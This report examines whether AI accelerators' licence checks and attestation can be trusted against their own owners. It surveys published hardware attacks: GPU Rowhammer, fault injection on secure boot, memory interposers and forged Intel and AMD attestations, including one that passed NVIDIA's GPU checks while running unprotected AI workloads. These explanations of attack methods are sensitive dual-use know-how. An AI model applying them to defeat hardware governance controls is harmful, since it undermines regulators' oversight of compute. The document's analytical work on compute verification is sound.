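Even without a takeover, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. This rate is about a billion FIT, or about 50,000 times the interruption rate of the Llama 3 run. The comparison mainly shows that FIT is the wrong unit for an attack, since the rate would drop to almost nothing once the attacker stopped.

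### NVIDIA's advice, and who has to follow it

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC. It also warned, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and system settings. AMD gave similar advice for its own cards and said in its *GPUHammer* notice that ECC will either fix such corruption or report it. GPUThor showed that this is not always true of NVIDIA's ECC, but none of the five attacks targeted AMD cards.

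By August 2026, NVIDIA no longer treated ECC as enough. It recommends combining ECC with memory isolation and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, according to guidance relayed by the security team of OSG, a research-computing network (OSG, 2026). It also advises customers who need more assurance to use data-centre products and review who shares each GPU. A driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the hardware. NVIDIA says that properly configured isolation can block or substantially limit host takeover. This is consistent with the attacks that used detected errors, but the GPUThor researchers report getting past isolation with an attack that used silent errors.

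This advice is reasonable for an owner who wants to keep other people out, but much less useful to a regulator, because the owner has to carry it out. Owners have a legitimate reason to leave ECC off, since it can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out such GPUs with ECC off by default. A regulator who relied on ECC would need proof that it was on, and the proof would probably have to come from the same chip.

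None of the five attacks targeted a licence check, secure boot or attestation. The attackers were ordinary users trying to take over somebody else's machine, whereas the owner of an accelerator already controls the host. GPUBreach's ability to read keys and change code in the GPU's main memory is more relevant to a dishonest owner. A licence meter that kept its count or its key there would be exposed. A separate security module with its own on-chip storage would avoid this particular effect, because Rowhammer affects the type of memory used for large capacities, which works differently from small on-chip memories.

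### Is high-bandwidth memory safer?

The successful attacks were all on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The accelerators that train large models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The few results for HBM so far are reassuring. GPUHammer caused no flips on the A100, and GPUThor caused none on the A30, another data-centre GPU with HBM. CyberInsider (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that the same patterns caused no flips on the HBM2e devices tested. The H100's newer HBM3 has additional error correction inside the memory chips, which probably hides single flips but perhaps not several at once.

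Read disturbance can flip bits in HBM. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 chips on laboratory boards and caused flips in every row they tested. They had switched off ECC, the periodic recharging of the cells and the built-in defences that depend on it, so the results do not show that an attacker could do the same in a working accelerator. In a separate test, the researchers worked out how an undocumented defence in one chip operated and found a way past it, so that defence at least is not a firm barrier.

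GPUThor argues that newer data-centre GPUs would still be open to takeover through silent errors, because their ECC has the same basic limits. An attacker would first have to produce the bit flips. Tests are scarce because GPU memory is soldered in place, so researchers have to buy or rent a whole card to test another sample, and cards can cost thousands of dollars.

More samples would help, but they couldn't settle the question as they can for random faults. Enough hours without a failure put an upper limit on the rate of random failures. Failed attacks don't put a similar limit on an attacker's chance of success, because the next attacker may use a better method. The evidence in 2025 correctly showed that ECC could correct every bit flip anyone had caused on an A6000, but within about a year this was no longer a good reason to rely on ECC.

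### Separate devices in nuclear weapons

The designers of American nuclear weapons built separate devices to guard against accidents and against unauthorised people. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes their aim as "always/never", meaning that a weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise.

In 1968, the United States required the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. Several devices help to meet these limits. Environmental sensors block arming until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Switches called strong links stay open until they receive a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a short circuit is extremely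 unlikely to produce. Components called weak links are necessary for detonation but fail early in a fire, so the weapon should stop working before the heat can damage the strong links.

The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into the weapon, is designed to prevent unauthorised use. President Kennedy ordered PALs in 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were in the custody of allied units under American guard. Some later versions use six-digit codes, so a single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. These versions also lock after a limited number of wrong guesses, so nobody can try all million codes.

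The strong link's pattern protects against a short circuit because it is unlike anything that happens by accident. It doesn't have to be secret, but a PAL code gives no protection once the wrong person knows it. A weapon can also have one protection without the other. Warheads on American submarine missiles have had modern accident protection without PALs, because the Navy relied on its crews and procedures to prevent unauthorised use.

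A 1961 accident also shows how a common cause can defeat several safeguards at once. A B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up released one of the bombs much as its crew would have, and several arming steps followed automatically. In a 1969 memo, Parker Jones, a weapons-safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

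Nuclear weapons are kept under armed guard, so a PAL mainly has to delay a thief until help arrives, whereas the owner of an AI chip can work on it undisturbed for years. The nuclear case is therefore a good argument for designing and testing the two protections separately, but it gives little reason to expect a coded lock on a commercial chip to hold as well as a PAL.

### Where the two aims meet

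Much of what makes a chip reliable also makes it harder to attack. ECC stopped four of the five GPU attacks and increased the time needed to take over the A6000 from about a minute to about four days. A small, separate licence checker has fewer parts that can fail and fewer that an attacker can reach. Monitoring helps catch both faults and attacks, since a sudden rise in corrected memory errors may mean a failing part or an attack in progress.

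But the same error reports can help the attacker. NVIDIA's GPUs let ordinary users see how many memory errors ECC has corrected, which is useful for spotting bad hardware. GPUThor used these counts to detect when its bit flips were succeeding. The paper also shows how a dishonest owner could get a healthy GPU replaced under warranty. NVIDIA treats a GPU as eligible for replacement once any bank runs out of spare memory rows, and the attack brought the A6000 to that point within 18 hours.

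Reliability and security conflict more seriously over retries. A reliable system tries again after a passing fault, but a secure one should count failures and eventually lock, because unlimited retries make an attack that works once in a million tries practical. A loose limit gives attackers more chances, while a strict one would sometimes lock out honest owners, particularly those with marginal chips that produce errors in bursts.

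Redundancy can also make an attack easier. If two checks must both approve a licence, an attacker has to defeat both, but adding a third check and taking a majority vote lets the attacker choose the two weakest. Backup copies of a secret key protect against a failed memory cell, but each copy is another place from which to steal it.

These conflicts are easier to manage if the licence checker is separate from the rest of the GPU. The GPU can then retry freely and report its errors in detail, while the checker limits attempts and reveals as little as possible about why it refused a licence. This arrangement will lock out some honest owners by mistake, so somebody must be able to restore their chips, and attackers will try to use that recovery process.

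## What has fault injection done to real security chips?

Researchers have used fault injection to get past the start-up checks of a games console, a phone chip and server processors, and to break into a crypto wallet. In several cases the designers had expected such attacks and built in defences. These attacks need physical access to the chip, unlike the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, which needed only the right to run programs. The owner of an accelerator has that physical access from the day of delivery.

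Attackers inject faults in three main ways. Voltage and clock glitching briefly disturbs the chip's power supply or the signal that times its operations. This affects the whole chip and usually requires altering the circuit board. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil held close to the chip disturbs only a small area and doesn't require touching the chip or changing the board. Laser light can change a single bit, but the attacker first has to open the package and expose the silicon.

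More precise fault injection methods aren't always more invasive. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (Joy, Soh and colleagues, 2024) rates electromagnetic pulses as the least invasive method, although they are more precise than voltage glitching. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected success rates of about 1.4% per attempt for voltage and clock glitching, 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers. These figures come from separate experiments on different chips, so they give only a rough ranking. A low success rate is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an attacker can usually restart the chip and try again.

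### One wrong decision at start-up

A signature check ends in a yes-or-no decision, however strong its mathematics. In a licensed accelerator, the first such decision would occur in the root of trust, when its permanent start-up code, called the boot ROM, either runs the firmware or blocks it. An attacker can target this decision without breaking the cryptography, by injecting a fault that makes the processor skip an instruction or take the wrong branch and run firmware that it should have rejected.

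From then on, the attacker's firmware controls the checks, because each stage of start-up verifies the next. It can load a modified licence checker that accepts any licence and reports no problems. The later signatures are as hard to forge as before, but the attacker no longer needs to forge them because the software that checks them is compromised. A separate security module with its own start-up code would not be compromised this way, but it would offer little protection if the compromised firmware could ignore its refusal.

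The boot ROM is part of the chip's circuitry, and no update can change it, so a flaw there stays in every chip already sold. The manufacturer can sometimes switch off the flawed feature, but otherwise the only repair is a new version of the chip.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013. Nobody publicly broke its start-up security until March 2026, when the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference. Hackers had broken into Sony's rival PlayStation 4 by 2016, according to Kotaku.

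The Xbox One's root of trust is a small security processor that checks the software before the rest of the system can start. Its boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft reviewed heavily, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. Microsoft also required two signatures on the firmware, added error correction to the instructions, isolated areas of memory from one another and disabled the debugging connections. Random delays during start-up made it harder for an attacker to time a fault.

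Gaasedelen got past the console's security by disturbing the supply voltage twice during one start-up. One fault left memory protection off, and the other made the processor run data that he had supplied. Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both succeeded together about once in 10,000 attempts. Requiring two faults made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but he could restart the console as often as he liked. He needed millions of restarts to find conditions that worked at all.

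The attack gave Gaasedelen control of every layer of software above the boot ROM. "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything," he said in his talk, reported in Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026). He could run unsigned code throughout the system and decrypt the console's games and firmware, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026).

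Microsoft can't patch the affected consoles. Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. The later Xbox One S and Xbox One X are immune to it but may have other weaknesses.

The twelve-year delay is evidence that careful design can protect a chip for a long time. An accelerator has a working life of about three years, so one that went unbroken for twelve would be obsolete long before anyone broke it. By 2026 newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One, and TechSpot judged the practical threat to Microsoft to be limited.

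However, the flaw had been in the silicon since 2013, so the delay is the time it took somebody with enough skill and patience to look in the right place and publish. An intelligence service that found the flaw in 2015 would have had no reason to announce it. A lack of motive probably also contributed to the delay, because from 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a restricted developer mode, which removed one common reason for breaking into a console. A company that wanted unlicensed use of thousands of accelerators would have a much stronger incentive than a games enthusiast.

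### A chip opened to attackers

People who fail to break a console seldom publish their attempts, so the Xbox One's record is little evidence of how hard anyone tried. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, ran something closer to a test with its RP2350, a microcontroller (a simple processor and memory on one chip) that costs about a dollar. The chip has secure boot, one-time fuses for secrets and security settings, and detectors that halt it when they sense a glitch. A small additional processor supports redundant checks and random delays.

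In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's fuse memory within a month. When nobody did, the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. By then it had four valid entries, all of which required physical access. Hextree, a security firm the company had hired, found further weaknesses. The table lists the main findings, as described in Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, and what became of them in the next version of the chip.

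| Found by | Method | Result | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Disturbing the fuse memory's power supply | Turned debugging back on after its permanent disablement | Fixed |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitching | Ran unsigned code | Fixed |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | Got unsigned firmware past the signature check | Fixed |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | Read and changed locked fuse memory | Fixed |
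| IOActive | Imaging the chip with an ion beam | Read fuse bits in combined pairs | Not fixed |

IOActive's method reads the memory directly rather than injecting faults, but it threatens the same secrets. The contestants later wrote up the work together in *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes five fault attacks that broke the guarantees of secure boot, despite countermeasures designed to prevent such attacks.

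Two of the failures came from weaknesses in a defence or right next to one. The chip guarded against power faults by reading a known value along with its security settings. The fault Cullen injected made the chip treat the known value as the settings, and that value happened to mean "debugging allowed". In Muench's case, the programmers had hardened the code that accepts a restart command, but the code that carries it out did not check what it received.

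Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in July 2025. Its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that correcting the boot ROM required changing some of the chip's wiring layers. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold over half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and the chips on those boards still have the flaws. About 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, with only some of the fixes, were also to go into boards.

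The revised chip lasted 14 months, until September 2026, when Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of the French crypto wallet maker Ledger, published *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026). The laboratory set up its own chip much as the contest had specified, with the glitch detectors at their highest sensitivity, then used a laser to restore debugging access and read out a secret. The attack required physical access, destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of equipment.

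The weakness was again outside the defence itself. The chip stores eight copies of the permanent "debugging off" setting and reads them by a three-of-eight vote, which protects the setting against an error in a single copy. But the designers also let trusted software override the setting, and the laboratory attacked that override. Raspberry Pi had said in 2025 that it had no plans for a further version but would react to new vulnerabilities.

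The revision closed the published attack routes, and the 2026 attack used a different one. The next attacker may not need $250,000. Courdesses built his own laser system on a limited budget to attack the original chip, and Ledger's laboratory used the equipment it already had, without testing whether a cheaper setup would work.

Raspberry Pi's second contest is also a rare public example of attacks failing. It began in July 2025 and asked for a way to extract secrets from the chip's encryption code through side channels. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier. Because the contest tested whether secrets leak, its result isn't evidence that the chip's defences against faults work.

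### What the countermeasures were worth

**Glitch detectors** respond to the kinds of disturbance they were designed to detect. Hextree found that the RP2350's detectors, at their most sensitive setting, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough to leave an attack feasible. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers affect such a small area that they could avoid triggering the detectors at all.

The ATECC508A, an older chip from the American manufacturer Microchip, had a similar gap. It stores secrets for other devices, including a crypto wallet. According to Hériveaux's *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory*, it had voltage sensors and a metal shield but no countermeasures against lasers. Hériveaux, who also works at Ledger's laboratory, defeated it with a laser.

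More sensitive detectors cause more false alarms for honest owners. A detector that halts the chip at every dip in voltage will sometimes halt it during normal training, because the current an accelerator draws rises and falls sharply. Operators of large clusters would press for less sensitive settings, which would also help attackers.

**Random delays** make an attacker miss more often but don't limit the number of attempts. The Xbox One and the RP2350 both had them. Hextree found that side-channel measurements could reveal the RP2350's delays, which undoes much of the benefit. After the contest, Raspberry Pi said it had overestimated both its glitch detection and the difficulty of injecting several faults when the timing is uncertain.

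**Repeated checks** force the attacker to cause several faults in one run. If each fault works 1% of the time and the faults are independent, getting past two checks takes 10,000 attempts on average, and getting past three takes a million. An attacker who can restart the chip freely can still make that many attempts, so repetition works best with a limit on attempts.

Repeating checks delayed attacks on Microchip's security chip but did not prevent them. In 2020, Ledger's laboratory reported an attack on the first version that used one laser fault, and in 2021 it reported one on the successor that used two. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) presented three new vulnerabilities in the next version. All the versions used the same silicon with different permanent code, so each kept the memory that had been the weak point.

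**Limits on attempts** are the obvious complement, but an attack on a crypto wallet made by Tangem shows how they can fail. The wallet is a plastic card containing a Samsung chip, and anyone with the card and its password can spend the owner's money. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* (July 2026) describes how the laboratory used a laser to set a new password without knowing the old one.

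The chip seemed to record each disturbance it detected, and the test cards stopped working permanently after about 256 of them. The researchers couldn't confirm that this was a deliberate counter, but they found a way to keep most disturbances from being recorded. This extended a card's life from a few minutes to over a day, long enough to find a fault that worked. The password command had no penalty for repeated failures. The defense would have been harder to evade if the chip had recorded every attempt before checking the password, rather than recording disturbances afterwards.

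**Certified secure elements** are chips designed to protect secrets against physical attack and evaluated by an accredited laboratory. The Samsung chip in Tangem's card is certified at EAL6+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme whose highest level is EAL7. Faults aimed at the chip's memories either had no effect or were detected. But Tangem's own firmware, which runs on the chip, checked only once whether the card was in password-recovery mode, and a fault during that check was enough to bypass it.

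After its first success, the laboratory repeated the attack on two more cards in about two hours each. Tangem can't fix cards already sold because they can't receive updates. Ledger's researchers recommend testing the condition at several points and storing yes and no as very different bit patterns, so that a small error produces neither.

The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw; Tangem says risk to everyday users* (2026) reports that Tangem called the risk to ordinary users "virtually non-existent" and pointed out that Ledger is one of its largest competitors. In *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report*, Nilov stressed on Tangem's behalf that the attack needs physical possession, invasive preparation and laboratory skills. This is a fair answer for a wallet, because a thief has to steal it first and the attack leaves visible damage. It doesn't reassure a regulator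 when the suspected attacker bought the chip legally and intends to keep it.

The same laboratory also tested TROPIC01, a secure element with a published design from the Czech company Tropic Square. A laser fault let unauthorised firmware pass the chip's start-up signature check. The laboratory at first concluded that a hardware barrier still protected the most sensitive secrets, even from an attacker in full control of the processor. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way through that barrier, and Ledger's researchers later found one too. In its *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), Tropic Square offered firmware measures to reduce the risk and promised hardened silicon for late 2026. It is withholding the technical details of the barrier flaw until spring 2027.

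These cases don't give a failure rate for secure elements, because laboratories publish successful attacks and rarely report failed ones. The cases do show that a chip's certificate doesn't cover software that someone else puts on it. A licence checker built on a certified secure element would need its own evaluation, including the code that acts on the result of the check.

### From small chips to accelerators

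Little physical testing of data-centre accelerators has been made public, so concern about them rests mostly on attacks against other chips. Server processors are probably the most similar. In 2021, Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin reported in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* that they had used voltage faults to run their own code on AMD's security processor, the small root of trust inside AMD's larger chips. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD's Zen server processors that existed at the time, and it exposed keys that the processors use for attestation.

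In 2023, members of the group used the same weakness to extract secrets from the component that protects disk encryption on many AMD computers. AMD replied that its processors' security protections typically didn't cover physical attacks, but that it was working on new hardware protections for future products. The Berlin results are good evidence that a large, expensive data-centre chip can be broken by the least precise family of attacks, but they don't establish that this is true of AMD's current processors, because the company has released newer generations since then.

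Ledger Donjon's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes an attack on MediaTek's Dimensity 7300, a phone chip nearly as modern as the accelerators in question. TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre process and makes NVIDIA's H100 on a process of a similar generation. Electromagnetic pulses gave the researchers full control of the chip from its boot ROM. Between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded, and the researchers could make about one a second, so the attack took only minutes once developed.

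The MediaTek result is evidence against relying on a chip's billions of tiny, closely packed transistors being too hard to disturb selectively. MediaTek told the researchers that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer chip, and that products with higher security needs should have their own countermeasures. RAND found that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack, which suggests that accelerators are similarly unprotected.

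Accelerators also differ from all these chips in ways that could slow an attacker. They are much larger than a phone chip, draw hundreds of watts through a heavy power supply, and share a complicated package with stacks of memory, which probably makes it harder to deliver a small, clean disturbance to the right place. Practice is also expensive, because each ruined sample costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of one dollar. But a large buyer can afford that, and the target inside the accelerator would still be a small processor running a short piece of permanent code.

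The lack of published attacks on accelerators is weak evidence that they are secure. The RP2350 was also unbroken after the first month of its first contest, but four entrants went on to win. Raspberry Pi paid each of them the full prize, $80,000 in all, and while the chip was still new, it learned of flaws that its engineers had missed. A regulator planning to rely on a chip's root of trust could require a similar contest before the chip goes on sale. The manufacturer would supply the samples, since few independent researchers can afford to destroy accelerators.

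## Can a chip's report about itself be trusted when its owner is the attacker?

A secure root of trust helps a regulator only if the regulator can check remotely what each chip is running, which is the purpose of attestation. In 2025 and 2026, however, researchers forged attestations from Intel and AMD server processors, and one team used a forged Intel attestation to pass NVIDIA's GPU checks while running AI workloads without protection. Most of these attacks required physical access to the machine.

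### From a secret key to a signed report

The measurement in an attestation is a hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded program that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The signed report also contains the firmware version and a random number that the verifier chooses each time so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.

A verifier can rely on a signature only if it knows whose key made it, so the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a particular genuine chip. The verifier checks both the certificate and the report. In the governance version that Ansari describes, an AI developer supplies the report and a regulator verifies it.

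The signature proves only that whoever signed the report had the private key. The verifier has to assume that the key is still inside the chip, that the processor measured the software correctly, and that the chip named in the report is the one doing the work. Researchers have broken each of these assumptions.

Real systems use longer chains of keys to authenticate a report. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's, in which a protected program creates the key that signs reports. A second protected program certifies that key using one derived from secrets in the processor, and Intel certifies that processor key. An attacker who steals the processor key can therefore create new signing keys at will, each with a valid chain back to Intel.

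### Four attacks on server memory

A server processor keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. Anyone who opens the server can reach these modules, so Intel and AMD processors encrypt protected data before sending it to them. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect single programs this way. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent.

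In each of four recent attacks, researchers inserted a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. None of the boards needed expensive equipment. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Published | Products affected | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical access to the memory | Read secrets, including an attestation key |
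| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Physical access to the memory | Read secrets and altered data |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Read secrets, including an Intel attestation key |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Altered data, read protected memory and forged an Intel attestation |

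WireTap and TEE.fail, both led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe memory traffic. They exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs without decrypting it, and the researchers worked out secret keys from these repetitions.

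In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. That key belonged to the program and was not the one that signs AMD's attestations. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's software, but not from a device attached to the memory wires.

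Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory as well. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, makes different addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker replace one piece of data with another. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates at start-up, but the attack introduces them afterwards. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say a defence would require fundamentally redesigning the memory encryption.

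*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes selected writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The paper compares encrypted server memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The lock keeps strangers from reading it, but the person writing in it can't tell that the latest entry is missing.

The DDRop team used this to attack Intel's attestation without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack worked even in TDX's optional stronger mode, which blocked the team's other attacks on TDX. This result is the closest to a regulator's problem because the attackers were misrepresenting their own software rather than spying on somebody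 else's.

### How far one stolen key goes

An attacker who steals an attestation key can use it to sign forged reports on any computer, including one with no protected area. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip, so every forged report carries the identity of the chip that lost the key. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine, up-to-date chip, the attacker can use one key to forge reports for 1,000 machines, but a regulator who keeps a register of chips would see the same identity 1,000 times.

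With a register in place, a dishonest owner would have to steal a key from every machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. If each server holds eight GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers. At 45 minutes per server, one team working round the clock would need about 13 months to steal every key, and twenty teams would need about 20 days. A register therefore makes cheating much more work, but it wouldn't stop a state or a large company.

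Some blockchain networks already have a similar problem because they admit any machine that passes attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of one of them, Secret Network, and received a master secret. They recommended that such networks stop trusting arbitrary machines. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum transactions a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and profit from other people's pending trades without being detected.

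A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by telling verifiers to stop accepting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists secure revocation among the things that verifying an AI treaty appears to need. But someone has to notice the theft first, and an owner who steals a key from their own machine won't report it. Revocation is also the wrong remedy for an attack like DDRop, where the key never leaves the processor and the processor's own firmware issues the false report.

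### How a genuine GPU report covered the wrong machine

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the trusted execution environment in NVIDIA's accelerators has to work with a protected virtual machine on the host, which relies on a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The GPU signs a report about itself, and software in the virtual machine passes it on. A remote verifier therefore also needs the host's attestation to know that this software is genuine and is using the GPU in the report.

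In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to make an unprotected host machine look like a protected one. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

The researchers used a genuine report that described a GPU in another computer. They did not extract a key from a GPU or change what it reported. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can have the other GPU sign each new number.

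How serious this attack is for a regulator depends on what the report is used to prove. If every registered GPU has to report its own firmware and meter reading, an owner gains little by borrowing another GPU's report, because that GPU has to submit its own report too. A claim about a workload, such as that a training run used approved software, is much more vulnerable because it depends on the connection between the host and the GPU, which the researchers faked.

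A verifier can also connect to the wrong machine when nobody has stolen a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an ordinary encrypted internet connection. All seven allowed an attacker to divert the connection to a compromised machine. The weakness affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

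### AMD's root secret

AMD generates its attestation reports in a small security processor inside the main chip, so reading the memory modules doesn't reveal the attestation key. The Berlin researchers who attacked AMD's security processor in 2021 needed voltage faults to reach such keys. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, made public in May 2026, a Chinese team used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys (Shen and Qin, 2026). Milan was the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

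AMD had designed these keys to survive a break-in. Each chip has its own root secret, *s*, and the attestation key depends on both *s* and the firmware version. If H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, then in simplified form the secret for firmware version *v* is

k(v) = H applied 255 − v times to s.

Version 10 of the firmware receives k(10). Hashing it once more gives k(9), but nobody can work backwards to k(11). If attackers break version 10 and AMD repairs the flaw in version 11, the attackers can't forge a report from the repaired version. A verifier who insists on version 11 should therefore be safe, provided no firmware can ever access *s*.

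Shen and Qin obtained *s*. They used a boot ROM flaw, which AMD had disclosed briefly in 2021, to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses holding critical secrets but had not properly blocked writes to them. An attacker who has *s* can calculate the key for every firmware version, so requiring the latest update no longer helps the verifier.

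Shen and Qin's software attack extracts a secret from AMD's Milan server chips. It requires administrator control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely. An owner already has both. Each chip's secret is different, so extracting one doesn't expose the rest, but an owner could repeat the attack across a fleet without opening any server. That makes it close to a class break, an attack that defeats every chip of a given type. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, which AMD has since replaced with newer generations.

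Other teams have forged AMD attestations without touching the hardware. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected data on the processor's internal network so that the security processor finished starting up without properly setting up the memory protections. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) reached a similar result by another route through the same network. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can read data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but it doesn't forge attestations.

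### Whose threat model?

AMD treats at least some of these software attacks as its responsibility. It issued a security notice about the Milan boot flaw and assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. But in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to the TEE.fail interposer attack, AMD said it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such attacks.

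Leaving physical security to the cloud company is defensible for most cloud customers, who mainly need protection from attacks on software. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain.

The position is still hard to reconcile with how companies sell the technology. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that these protections are supposed to withstand physical access. Confidential computing promises to protect data even from the cloud provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a dishonest technician, a supplier or a government order could provide the brief physical access DDRop needs.

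The exclusion leaves out the attacker who matters most to a regulator, the owner. An owner also has less to lose than a cloud company caught spying on its customers, especially if the owner is a state that controls the site and can keep inspectors out.

The manufacturer's honesty also matters in a treaty, because whoever controls its signing keys can issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that if a party distrusts the designer, somebody has to check that at least the security module matches its published design and that the design has no backdoor. The paper also suggests the two sides could produce the reference measurements together instead of accepting the designer's.

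### Checking that memory is current

The most direct fix for DDRop is a freshness check, which lets a processor detect old data. Encryption that changes with every write would also remove the repetitions that WireTap and TEE.fail relied on. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had such protections. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped them when it moved SGX to servers, where the protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

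Memory size matters because the processor needs a record of the latest version of every block. A terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so the records can't all fit on the chip. The usual solution is a tree of hashes. Each hash covers a small group of blocks, a higher hash covers a group of those hashes, and so on up to a single value that stays on the chip. If anyone restores an old block, the hashes above it no longer match. With groups of eight, the tree needs 12 levels for a terabyte, and checking them slows memory access.

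Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption circuits in its current processors, so this repair would require new hardware. It would also make memory slower.

A licence checker could avoid most of this overhead. It needs to protect a key, a counter and a short program, which fit in memory on the chip itself, where an interposer in a memory slot can't reach them. The high-bandwidth memory of large accelerators is also harder to reach than a server's memory modules, because it sits inside the chip's package. The main exposure is on the host, so a regulator would be safer relying on reports that the accelerator's own security module produces and signs than on reports that depend on the host being uncompromised.

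### Encrypting a whole rack

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system, in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it extends confidential computing to the whole rack and encrypts every data connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. Protecting the hosts and GPUs as one system could make it harder to pass off another computer's GPU as part of the rack.

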